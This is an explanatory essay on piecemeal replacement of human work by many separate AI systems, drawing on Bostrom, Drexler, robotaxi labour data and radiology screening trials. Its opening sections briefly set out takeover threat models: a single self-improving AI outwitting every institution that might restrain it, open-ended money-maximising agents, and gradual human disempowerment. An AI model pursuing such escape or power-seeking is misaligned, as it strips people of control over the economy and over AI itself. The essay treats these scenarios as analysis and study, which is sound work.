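# How many specialised AI systems could replace human roles without any single unified AI

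## The scenario: many separate AI systems and no single one in charge

Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over most human work without any single AI system being in charge. In this scenario, a haulage firm buys a system that drives its lorries, a hospital buys one that reads X-rays, a bank has a chatbot answer customers before they reach its call centre, and a software company gives its programming to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools or acting on other systems. Different companies build and own these systems. Each purchase has an ordinary reason, usually cost or speed. No person or machine decides that people should stop working, but after enough purchases people contribute little to what the economy produces.

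Piecemeal replacement has no moment when control passes to AI, so anyone looking for signs of it would look at payrolls, prices and contracts rather than the behaviour of one machine. The better-known takeover scenario has such a moment and only one actor. A single system learns to improve its own design, each version designs a better successor, and before long the system can outwit every person and institution that might restrain it. It then pursues its own goals.

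### One power or many

The usual vocabulary for this contrast comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine without rivals would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

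In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems and their owners hold power and no single one dominates. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short entry by Raemon and Dakara on a forum for AI safety researchers, defines it as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

The number of AI systems in a world does not determine whether it is a singleton. Bostrom points out that a singleton can contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, just as a liberal democracy does. An economy full of specialised AI systems would therefore still be a singleton if one government or company had the final say over all of them.

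All singletons can solve global coordination problems, which a multipolar world may be unable to do. Bostrom's examples are arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality after one group gains a decisive technological lead, and evolutionary competition with terrible results. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores the last of these, describing futures in which unguided competition keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but the result is still dystopian. A singleton could change the terms on which agents compete, whereas a firm or country that decides to stop automating in a multipolar world may find that the others continue.

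None of this makes a singleton the safer choice, because if it goes bad, so does a whole civilisation. A single state with a ruinous economic system loses ground to its neighbours, and some of its people leave. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, while the economist Robin Hanson has argued the opposite. Even if Bostrom is right, a long multipolar period could come first, and much human work could disappear during it.

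### Drexler's picture: services in place of an agent

K. Eric Drexler, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest account of how separate AI systems could cover nearly everything people do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called comprehensive AI services. The model starts from the kinds of AI that companies already sold at the time, such as translation, image recognition, speech recognition and internet search. Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in a summary of the report also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019), defines a service more tightly as an AI system that delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time.

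Translation is Drexler's standard example. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and stops. To translate well, perhaps better than any human, it might need deep knowledge of chemistry or history, but it would still only translate. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) compared this with physical machines. Alexander observed that the human body can run, lift and fight, but the car, the crane and the gun are three different machines because engineers had no need to combine all three abilities in one.

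Researchers develop AI services by choosing a problem, defining a space of possible solutions, writing down an objective, and running an optimisation method that finds a system which scores well. The product can be fixed software that the developer tests before release. The developer also makes the improvements. For example, a company collects the experience of a whole fleet of self-driving cars, trains a better version on it, and sends that version out, so no car has to rewrite itself. Large services also call on smaller ones. A car that takes spoken instructions contains separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what the passenger meant.

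The word "comprehensive" depends on a further step, the automation of AI development itself. Drexler starts from the hypothesis that advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks bit by bit. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so he concludes that advances in AI will automate those too. The conclusion follows, but the argument offers no support for the hypothesis that machines can do every human task. If the hypothesis is true, the services will include some that develop new services. When a client wants something that no existing system does, these development services will build it or assemble it from existing systems, so no kind of work will stay permanently out of reach. Drexler treats "comprehensive" as the equivalent of "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), except that the generality belongs to the whole collection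 rather than to any single member.

In this scenario, progress could also become very fast without a central self-improving machine, because better development tools help produce even better ones. Drexler pointed to early cases from 2017, in which programs searched for better neural network designs and training procedures. People had to define the options the programs searched, and he expected this dependence on human insight to last for some time. The model doesn't assume that tasks will be automated in any particular order or at any particular pace.

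Drexler also thought that competition would not force people to hand over control completely. Machines will make the decisions where speed determines the outcome, as in missile guidance or high-frequency trading, because a side that waits for human judgement may lose. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a set of excellent options, and a person can pick one, quickly if necessary. Senior decision makers will probably keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them. This is plausible, but it protects only a small number of jobs. A company would still fit Drexler's description if it employed almost nobody except a board that chose among plans drawn up by machines, with machines doing everything else.

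He wrote only a few lines about employment. He noted that "one person's service may be another person's threat," listed jobs among the things under threat, and warned that economic disruption could be more acute and arrive sooner than people expected. His main concern was safety, and he wanted to show that bounded services could supply everything people hoped to get from a single superintelligent agent, at lower risk. The 2019 model therefore explains well how automation could become nearly complete without a unified AI, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to people.

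### General-purpose models and the second look in 2023

Drexler published his report in January 2019. A month later OpenAI released its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, and the industry went in a direction he had written very little about. Developers now train large, general-purpose AI models, which they or their customers can adapt to many kinds of work. The same underlying model can translate, summarise documents, write code and answer medical questions.

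Two early readers saw a related weakness. Shah thought recent AI research showed that systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, outperform systems that engineers assemble from designed parts. Shah agreed that services would probably come earlier, since structured approaches need less computing power, but thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. Alexander doubted that narrow training could handle situations with few precedents, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People rely on common sense in those situations, and common sense seems to come from knowing a little about thousands of different things. Drexler held that a system could have such broad knowledge and still provide a service, without goals of its own.

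In 2023 Drexler revisited his report. He acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had shown that one technology could provide many. He saw this as compatible with his model, because generality makes specialisation easier. Extra training on a narrow field, or a well-written set of instructions, turns a general model into a translator or a coding assistant that is cheaper and more reliable in that role. In 2019 he had also argued that packing every ability into a single agent would add complexity for no benefit. He thought language models weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively, and he now believed general agents were easier to achieve than he had supposed and likely to appear.

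Others who reconsidered the model that year were more critical, and their most useful criticism concerned cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Companies would begin with the most profitable tasks and automate the others over decades. Now suppose that a general-purpose model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each new task costs $1 billion. Automating the first task still costs $1 trillion, but automating a hundred costs about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. Automation would then be closer to sudden than gradual. How sudden is uncertain, because models can be more or less general. The same critique includes a guess, too broad to narrow this down much, that a model able to automate nearly everything would need between a hundred thousand and ten billion times as much training computation as one barely general enough for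 a few valuable tasks.

In this revised picture, specialised systems still exist because large models are expensive to run. A firm that only needs translation has good reason to compress the general model into something smaller, while the work of a chief executive might justify paying for the most general model available. But the specialised systems are no longer developed independently, so a defect in one base model can appear in every product derived from it. Only a handful of companies may be able to afford a leading base model.

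Critics also disputed the claim that agents offer little beyond what services provide. Someone who wants more money, and does not mind how it is made, has an obvious use for an agent with an open-ended instruction to earn it. Drexler had named money-maximising agents as a particularly difficult problem in 2019, so the disagreement is mostly about how strongly people will be tempted to use such agents.

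A sharper dispute was over whether many copies of one model count as many systems. One side pointed out that the copies share values and memories, receive upgrades together and have no factions, so they look more like one entity than an economy of services. The other side replied that copies of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, did not pursue long-term plans together. Each provided a limited service, and its behaviour changed with its instructions.

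The dispute matters because Bostrom defined a singleton broadly. He wrote that if all sufficiently advanced individuals came to hold fundamentally the same values, they would together count as an agency in his broad sense, and so as a singleton. A million copies that all act on values from their shared base might meet that description without anyone having planned it. If each copy instead pursues the goals of whoever is paying for it, a thousand rival firms can run on the same base and remain rivals. The scenario of piecemeal replacement assumes this second case, so "separate" has to mean that the systems have different owners and different instructions, even if they were not built independently.

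### Tasks, jobs and the arithmetic of replacement

Judging whether such systems replace people requires distinguishing tasks from jobs. A task is one unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks that one person does. Machines take over tasks, and the resulting loss of human work is called displacement. Reinstatement occurs when new tasks appear that employ people, offsetting some or all of the displacement.

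Suppose a translator's job consists of ten tasks that each take a tenth of the working day. Machines learn to do nine of them, including drafting, looking up terms and formatting, but a person is still needed to find out from the client what the text is for. The translator can now spend the whole day on that one task and get through ten times as many texts. If clients want no more translation than before, an agency with a hundred translators now needs only ten, and it would need all hundred only if demand grew tenfold.

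In general, if machines do a share *a* of the tasks, human time per unit of output falls to (1 − *a*) of what it was, and

employment (new ÷ old) = (1 − *a*) × demand (new ÷ old).

The share *a* is the automation rate. The table applies the formula to the translation agency.

| Tasks that machines do | Output per worker | Employment if demand stays flat | Employment if demand doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
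| 0 of 10 | 1× | 100% | 200% |
| 5 of 10 | 2× | 50% | 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 5× | 20% | 40% |
| 9 of 10 | 10× | 10% | 20% |
| 10 of 10 | no workers needed | 0% | 0% |

Automating a later task cuts the remaining human work by a larger proportion than automating an early one. Going from eight automated tasks to nine halves the human work in each translation, the same proportional cut as the first five tasks together. With nine of the ten tasks automated, machines still could not do a translator's whole job, but if demand stayed flat, ninety in a hundred translators would have lost their jobs.

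Demand would have to grow tenfold for all the translators to keep their work. If the machines cost next to nothing and competition between agencies passes the whole saving on to clients, the price of a translation falls to a tenth. Clients who keep spending the same total would then buy ten times as much, and employment would hold. If they spend half as much in total, half the translators keep their work. Machines do cost something, so the price would fall less and a tenfold rise in sales would be harder to reach. People would buy much more of some goods if they were cheaper, but they want others, such as tax returns, only once a year at any price.

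Reinstatement reduces how much demand must grow to keep everyone employed. If the new way of working creates two new human tasks of the old size, such as checking machine drafts and keeping a client's glossary up to date, each text takes three-tenths of the original human time instead of one-tenth. Demand then has to grow to only about 3.3 times its original level. New tasks can also appear in other trades. But a general-purpose model that learned the old tasks may learn the new ones too.

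Up to the ninth task, the machines complement the translator, meaning that they raise the value of the work the translator still does. With the tenth, they become a substitute. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar scenarios that centres on this change, and *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains the reasoning. So far, machines have on balance complemented human labour and raised wages. Once a machine can do everything a person can do, it is hard to see how the person could earn more than the machine costs to run, which could be less than a person needs to live on. Owners of capital, which includes AI, would then receive all the income, which would be very large, and everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution. Bostrom makes this outcome conditional on cheap substitutes that arrive quickly, light regulation and secure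 property rights.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in the same guide, expects smart machines to always complement human workers, though which workers they complement will change. His example is a doctor, whose real work he sees as being a therapist, friend, persuader and motivational coach. He predicts that people who are good at working with the machines will become extremely rich and employ many others in what he calls personal servant roles. This future would have plenty of jobs, but perhaps most workers would not choose it. Cowen and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether some task will always be left for people, either because machines cannot do it or because customers want a human to do it.

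### Three claims

The scenario as a whole combines three claims, any of which could fail while the others hold.

- Replacement spreads from industry to industry. The low cost of adapting a general-purpose model is a reason to expect this. It would fail if systems that work well in one trade kept stalling in the next, because mistakes there cost too much or because the law insists on a person.
- Competition drives the spread. A firm that keeps its staff while its rivals cut their costs will lose customers, so it follows them, whether or not its owners like where this leads. But a state monopoly can automate too, and competition can also work as a brake if customers walk away from companies whose machines serve them badly.
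- Little human work remains at the end. For this, output per worker has to outgrow demand, and displacement has to outrun reinstatement, across most of the economy and not just in a few trades. The extreme case is what the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a production web, in which automated companies trade with one another and need no human input. Some writers fear that gradual disempowerment would follow: people would lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any takeover.

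## Driving: robotaxis and people who drive for pay

A robotaxi is a taxi driven entirely by software, with nobody in the driver's seat. Passengers book it through an app, as with Uber or Lyft. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States and opened its first full-time commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023. Its cars do the main task of a taxi driver, but other parts of the job still need people, and human drivers still carry most passengers in the same cities.

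### The work that remains

When a Waymo car's software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent, a person at a screen who may be thousands of miles away. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these agents answer specific requests and do not watch the cars continuously, and that the software can use or reject their advice.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet was providing over 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride took less than two minutes of an agent's time. Judging by the totals in Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025), a passenger spends roughly a quarter of an hour in the car. A human driver would have worked for all of that time, as well as during the wait for a request and the drive to the pick-up point.

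The remaining work can also move abroad. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The American staff include a team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

How often the cars need help is harder to establish. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in early 2026, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. California's regulator publishes partial data for Waymo. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in the state made 161,824 stops in which a remote agent helped, about 4 for every 100 rides (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The count may miss requests that agents answered while the car kept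 moving. The number of these stops per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so a fleet that drives more miles will need more help unless the software improves.

Companies also differ in how much control they give remote staff. Tesla told Markey that its operators can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo said its staff had never driven a robotaxi remotely on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Remote staff can still lead a car into errors when they only give advice. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave it incorrect information.

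More of the remaining work takes place at depots, where people clean the cars, change tyres and calibrate sensors. Much of it is low-status. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots who had found human faeces on the back seats. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some of the people who clean and service the cars used to drive for Lyft.

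These jobs are a case of reinstatement, and the industry emphasises them. Burleigh (2026), in *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*, quotes an estimate from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that companies will need about 190 workers for every 1,000 vehicles. The estimate counts only the vehicles that companies build and deploy each year, not all those on the road. The same study expects 9 million vehicles over 15 years to create about 114,000 jobs, including those in manufacturing, or about 13 jobs for every 1,000 vehicles on the road. If each vehicle displaced one driver, the new jobs would make up for about one lost job in 80.

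When a taxi has no driver, some of the driver's tasks are not clearly assigned to anyone. Leah Kaplan, a researcher at George Washington University, observed that people impressed by a driverless car easily forget what else the driver provided. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), she explains that removing the driver splits the work into new roles, such as customer support, fleet maintenance and incident coordination. It is not obvious who should now wake a passenger at the end of a late ride. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep in a robotaxi in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door. A taxi driver would have turned round and spoken to him, but here a public emergency service did the job, at no cost to the taxi company.

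### Waymo's size in late 2026

By November 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas, and its fleet had grown beyond the 3,000 cars it had in February. In California, where companies must report their operations to the state, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than in September 2025. This was its busiest month in the state so far, although Hubbard notes that rides that quarter were 3% below the previous quarter because July and August were weak.

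Nationally, Waymo's growth has fallen short of its target. In December 2025 the company said it was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It announced 500,000 in March, and in mid-November a spokesperson still said "over half a million", according to FutureSearch, a forecasting service. Over roughly the same period, Waymo's driverless miles rose by about half, to 6 million a week.

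Rides and miles can diverge because the cars drive many miles without a passenger. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 47.9% of them without a rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests several possible causes. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, cars may have been preparing for new service areas, and an interruption to freeway driving may have left cars poorly distributed.

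Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed 86 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California between August 2023 and December 2025 and found a passenger aboard for about 54% of them. That share rose from 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. An earlier estimate for ordinary Uber and Lyft cars put the empty share at over 40%, so removing the driver has not much changed the share of miles driven empty. But Waymo bears the cost of its own empty cars, whereas Uber drivers supply the car and the time when they drive without a passenger.

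Waymo's service is large enough in its oldest markets for human drivers to notice. The data firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis took 15% of the value of ride-hailing bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Waymo's rivals Motional and Zoox, which Amazon owns, sell driverless rides in Las Vegas, according to *Driverless taxis in Los Angeles* (2026) by Robocab Radar, which tracks services by city. Tesla's service in San Francisco still had an operator in the car.

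None of this shows that replacing the driver already saves money. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. The division also includes other ventures, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Investors are funding a service they expect to become cheaper than a human driver.

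### What happened to drivers' pay

Uber and Lyft are platforms that match passengers with drivers who use their own cars. They keep a share of each fare, called the platform fee rate. Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings, compared five cities with robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the rest of the country. In 2026 it published two sets of results that seem at first to conflict.

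| Measure for human drivers | Period | Five robotaxi cities | Rest of the US or nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform fee rate | Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 | −17.6% | +6.9% |
| Median platform fee per trip | Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 | $2.61 to $2.25 | $2.97 to $3.54 |
| Bonus pay per trip | Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 | +186% | +41% |
| Trips per hour | Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | −5.3% | −2.6% |
| Share of online time with a passenger | Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | −2.5% | −2.1% |

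The later results, in Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, look good for drivers. The largest change was in San Francisco, where the median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip while the median fare stayed at $16.95. Drivers earned 16% more per quarter than two years before. One plausible reading is that Uber and Lyft gave up some of their margin to stop drivers from leaving.

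Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway. Average gross pay per trip nationwide reached a record $15.78 in the second quarter of 2026, up 7.6% from a year earlier, according to separate figures from Gridwise.

The earlier results were worse for drivers. Gridwise Analytics (2026) announced in January that gross hourly pay was falling in three of the five robotaxi markets while it rose nationwide. Quartz, covering the same study, reported that pay per trip had risen in most of the cities, but that hourly base pay had fallen in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The increase per trip was small, and drivers waited longer between rides.

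San Francisco therefore appears in both sets, with lower hourly base pay in one and higher quarterly earnings in the other. Both can be true, because a driver who works more hours can earn more in a quarter at a lower hourly rate. The periods also differ, and the platforms may have raised pay in the first half of 2026. Base pay presumably leaves out bonuses, which nearly tripled per trip in the five cities over the two years. But separate payments that Gridwise calls incentives fell from 41 cents a trip to 18 cents.

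In Los Angeles, the fee rate fell by only 3.3%. Using Gridwise data, Tidmarsh reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (October 2026) that the city's drivers had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. The fee rate in Atlanta fell from 18.4% to 13.1%, but a drivers' union there also blames Waymo for lower pay (Landymore, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, 2026). Drivers can earn less even when the fee rate falls if they get too few trips.

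Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said the company can see that it has not eliminated jobs in the markets where it has operated for a few years. This is hard to test with ordinary job figures, because Uber and Lyft drivers choose their own hours and a platform that needs fewer of them does not have to lay anyone off. Drivers would instead wait longer between passengers, until some quit. The fall in trips per hour fits that pattern, but too many new drivers joining would have the same effect.

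### Why the effect of robotaxis is hard to isolate

Gridwise warns that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other influences on drivers' pay, such as local supply and demand, the season and the platforms' pricing software. Robotaxi companies also did not choose cities at random, and the cities they chose may already have been following different trends from the rest of the country.

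Another problem is that the comparison begins in the second quarter of 2024, but Waymo had been selling driverless rides in San Francisco since August 2023. The figures for that city therefore describe what happened while an existing service grew. By the end of the period, robotaxis had also started to spread to places such as Miami and Dallas, so the "rest of the country" was no longer free of them. This would tend to hide part of any effect.

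Differences among the five cities also make it hard to attribute the fall in the platform fee rate to robotaxis alone. Robotaxis had about the same share of bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles, yet the rate fell by 46.3% in San Francisco and 3.3% in Los Angeles. If robotaxis caused the fall in San Francisco, some local condition must have made their effect much stronger there. It is just as possible that the local condition itself caused most of the fall.

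The mix of drivers in the data may also change. If low earners quit first, average earnings rise even if no driver is better off. A more convincing study would follow the same drivers over time, including those who quit, in similar cities that robotaxis entered at different dates.

Passenger data don't settle whether robotaxis take work from human drivers. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used electronic receipts to compare 268 Uber customers who took up Waymo with 9,493 in the same markets who never rode in one. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate in both groups, while the Waymo users' total rides rose by 11%. Robotaxis seem to have added to these users' trips without replacing many Uber rides, which is evidence against the view that each robotaxi ride replaces one with a human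 driver. But the sample is small and consists of unusually heavy users, who might have taken even more Uber rides without Waymo.

### Uber's problem during a long transition

A platform that plans to replace its drivers needs most of them to stay until the replacement is complete. Uber paid $20.8 billion to about 8.8 million drivers and couriers worldwide in the second quarter of 2025. It cannot buy enough driverless cars to replace them all at once, and drivers who expect worse earnings can leave at any time.

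UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes a working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin on platforms that use both driverless cars and human drivers. Once a platform has bought a driverless car, the purchase cost is sunk, and each ride the car gives saves a payment to a driver. The platform therefore has a reason to give driverless cars the best fares, such as airport runs. Human drivers then earn less, and some quit. If they quit faster than the platform adds cars, passengers cannot get rides.

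The researchers built a simulator from 1.1 million trips taken in New York City around midday on workdays in January 2020. At the start, 13,000 human-driven cars and no driverless ones served 93% of ride requests. As driverless cars joined the fleet, the platform favoured them and human drivers began to leave. When service fell below a threshold, the platform went back to favouring human drivers so that fewer would leave, until it had enough driverless cars to operate without them. At the end, 9,000 driverless cars served 84% of requests.

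The platform in this model ends up with no drivers and serves fewer people than before, with most of the losses on the outskirts. Service drops by about 5% in Times Square and by 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island. Waiting times rise by about a minute in Times Square and by an average of 20 minutes in some suburbs. These numbers come from one city at one time of day and depend on assumptions about how drivers react, so they are a poor forecast for any particular place. The mechanism applies more widely. It also gives Uber a reason to pay drivers more during the transition, which would fit the San Francisco figures without implying that drivers are safe in the long run.

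Human drivers fare better in another model. Tunay Tunca, Yi Xu and Daehoon Noh compared a platform such as Uber with a separate company that owns its driverless cars, as Waymo does. The platform can attract more drivers by taking a smaller commission and reduce their number by taking a larger one. Its rival has to buy cars in advance and loses a lot of money if they sit idle. In Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), Tunca and Xu conclude that platforms are likely to survive unless robotaxis become much cheaper to run. General Motors gave up on its robotaxi company, Cruise, as costs mounted amid technical and regulatory problems.

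This result depends heavily on cost, and robotaxi rides usually still cost the passenger more than human-driven ones. The ratings and research company S&P Global expects robotaxi fares to eventually fall more than 60% below the fare for a single ride with a human driver. It projects that robotaxis will provide about 10% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many trips as human drivers around 2041. If S&P Global is right about fares, the condition that protects drivers in Tunca and Xu's model would no longer hold. Uber could survive even if its drivers lose their work, since it can put driverless cars on its own platform. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expects robots of some kind to handle most of its trips within 20 years.

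### Trucks, China and the law

Driverless freight began later and on fewer routes. The American company Aurora started running trucks without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer at the truck manufacturer's request, although the software continued to drive. This kind of service covers the long motorway stretch between two terminals, so human drivers still handle local collection and delivery. Aurora also uses remote assistance staff, and it was among the seven companies that would not tell Markey how often these staff intervene.

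In China, Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go on a scale comparable to Waymo's. It reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, while Waymo provided 4.08 million in California alone a year later. Separate companies on two continents have automated the same job with systems they developed independently, as one would expect if AI replaced human roles piecemeal.

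Lawmakers can keep people in the job by requiring a human in the vehicle. New York State law still required drivers in 2025 to keep a hand on the steering wheel, which ruled out an ordinary driverless taxi service. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks, with strong support from the drivers' union, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Drivers in Atlanta have also asked for regulation. They held a rally against Waymo's expansion and circulated a petition in July 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026).

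Regulators have more often limited where and how the cars operate. In August 2026, California's utilities commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area, to 18 counties. Three months later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from freeways after three drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco highway. The department called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then stopped using freeways in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

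San Francisco complains that robotaxis cause obstructions. The cars malfunctioned during a power cut and added to traffic jams on 4 July 2026, and the city took its concerns to Washington (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). A federal lawmaker has since proposed national standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

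These restrictions apply despite a good crash record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also calls for better federal data. A car can be safer than a human driver on an average mile and still fail in situations that most drivers handle easily, such as a row of cones or a police officer's signal. Regulators respond to those failures, and the restrictions can reduce the company's business. Earlier in 2026, Waymo had already stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its weekly rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then recovered after the cars returned to the freeways.

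## Diagnosis: AI that reads scans and works through cases

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it obvious that software would read images better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Software did become very good at reading images, but when the ten years ended in 2026, many health services were still short of radiologists.

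Employment of radiologists rose instead. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record number of training places that year, and the average radiologist earned about $520,000, roughly 50% more than in 2015. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists put the country's shortage of consultant radiologists at 29% for 2024, with the number of complex scans growing faster than the number of doctors to read them. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

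Reading images is only one part of a radiologist's job, though the 2016 forecast treated it as the whole job. With much of the software that hospitals buy, doctors still read the images themselves.

### What the software takes over

Many AI products for radiology look for one thing, such as a bleed in the brain or a broken wrist. The software marks the suspicious spot, but a radiologist still reads the whole scan, because a program that finds bleeding may miss a tumour. Other products sort scans by urgency. Moving a probable stroke to the top of the list can get that patient treated sooner, but radiologists still have the same number of scans to read.

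Both kinds of product can add work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, explains that radiologists have to check everything the software flags to work out which findings are real.

Software reduces human work much more when it gives a result without a doctor. The clearest example is software that screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. American regulators authorised it in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software's result determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. In the main trial, which had 900 participants, the software caught 87.2% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*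 (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' diagnoses.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease. At those rates the software would refer about 87 of them to a specialist, along with about 84 healthy people, and would miss 13. Specialists would examine 171 people instead of 1,000. Software that makes many mistakes can therefore replace most of the human work, provided nobody checks the patients it clears. But if many of the 1,000 would otherwise have skipped their eye examination, specialists could see more patients than before.

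### The Swedish breast screening trial

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) independently, since one may notice what the other missed. This doubles the labour, and the vast majority of the images are clear (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). Breast radiologists are scarce in many regions, and programmes are extending screening to more age groups.

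The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could replace most second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to see. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a later study of the same software.

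| Result | With AI support | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading workload fell by 44%, from about two readings per woman to a little over one. By the formula used for the translation agency, a screening programme would need about 79% more mammograms to keep the same number of radiologists busy reading them.

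Even if screening with AI found more cancers, a single reader might also miss more. Missed cancers would show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The trial's main test was whether the AI group's rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher than the other group's. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, the final analysis, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, reports that the ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group passed because the top of that range is below 1.20.

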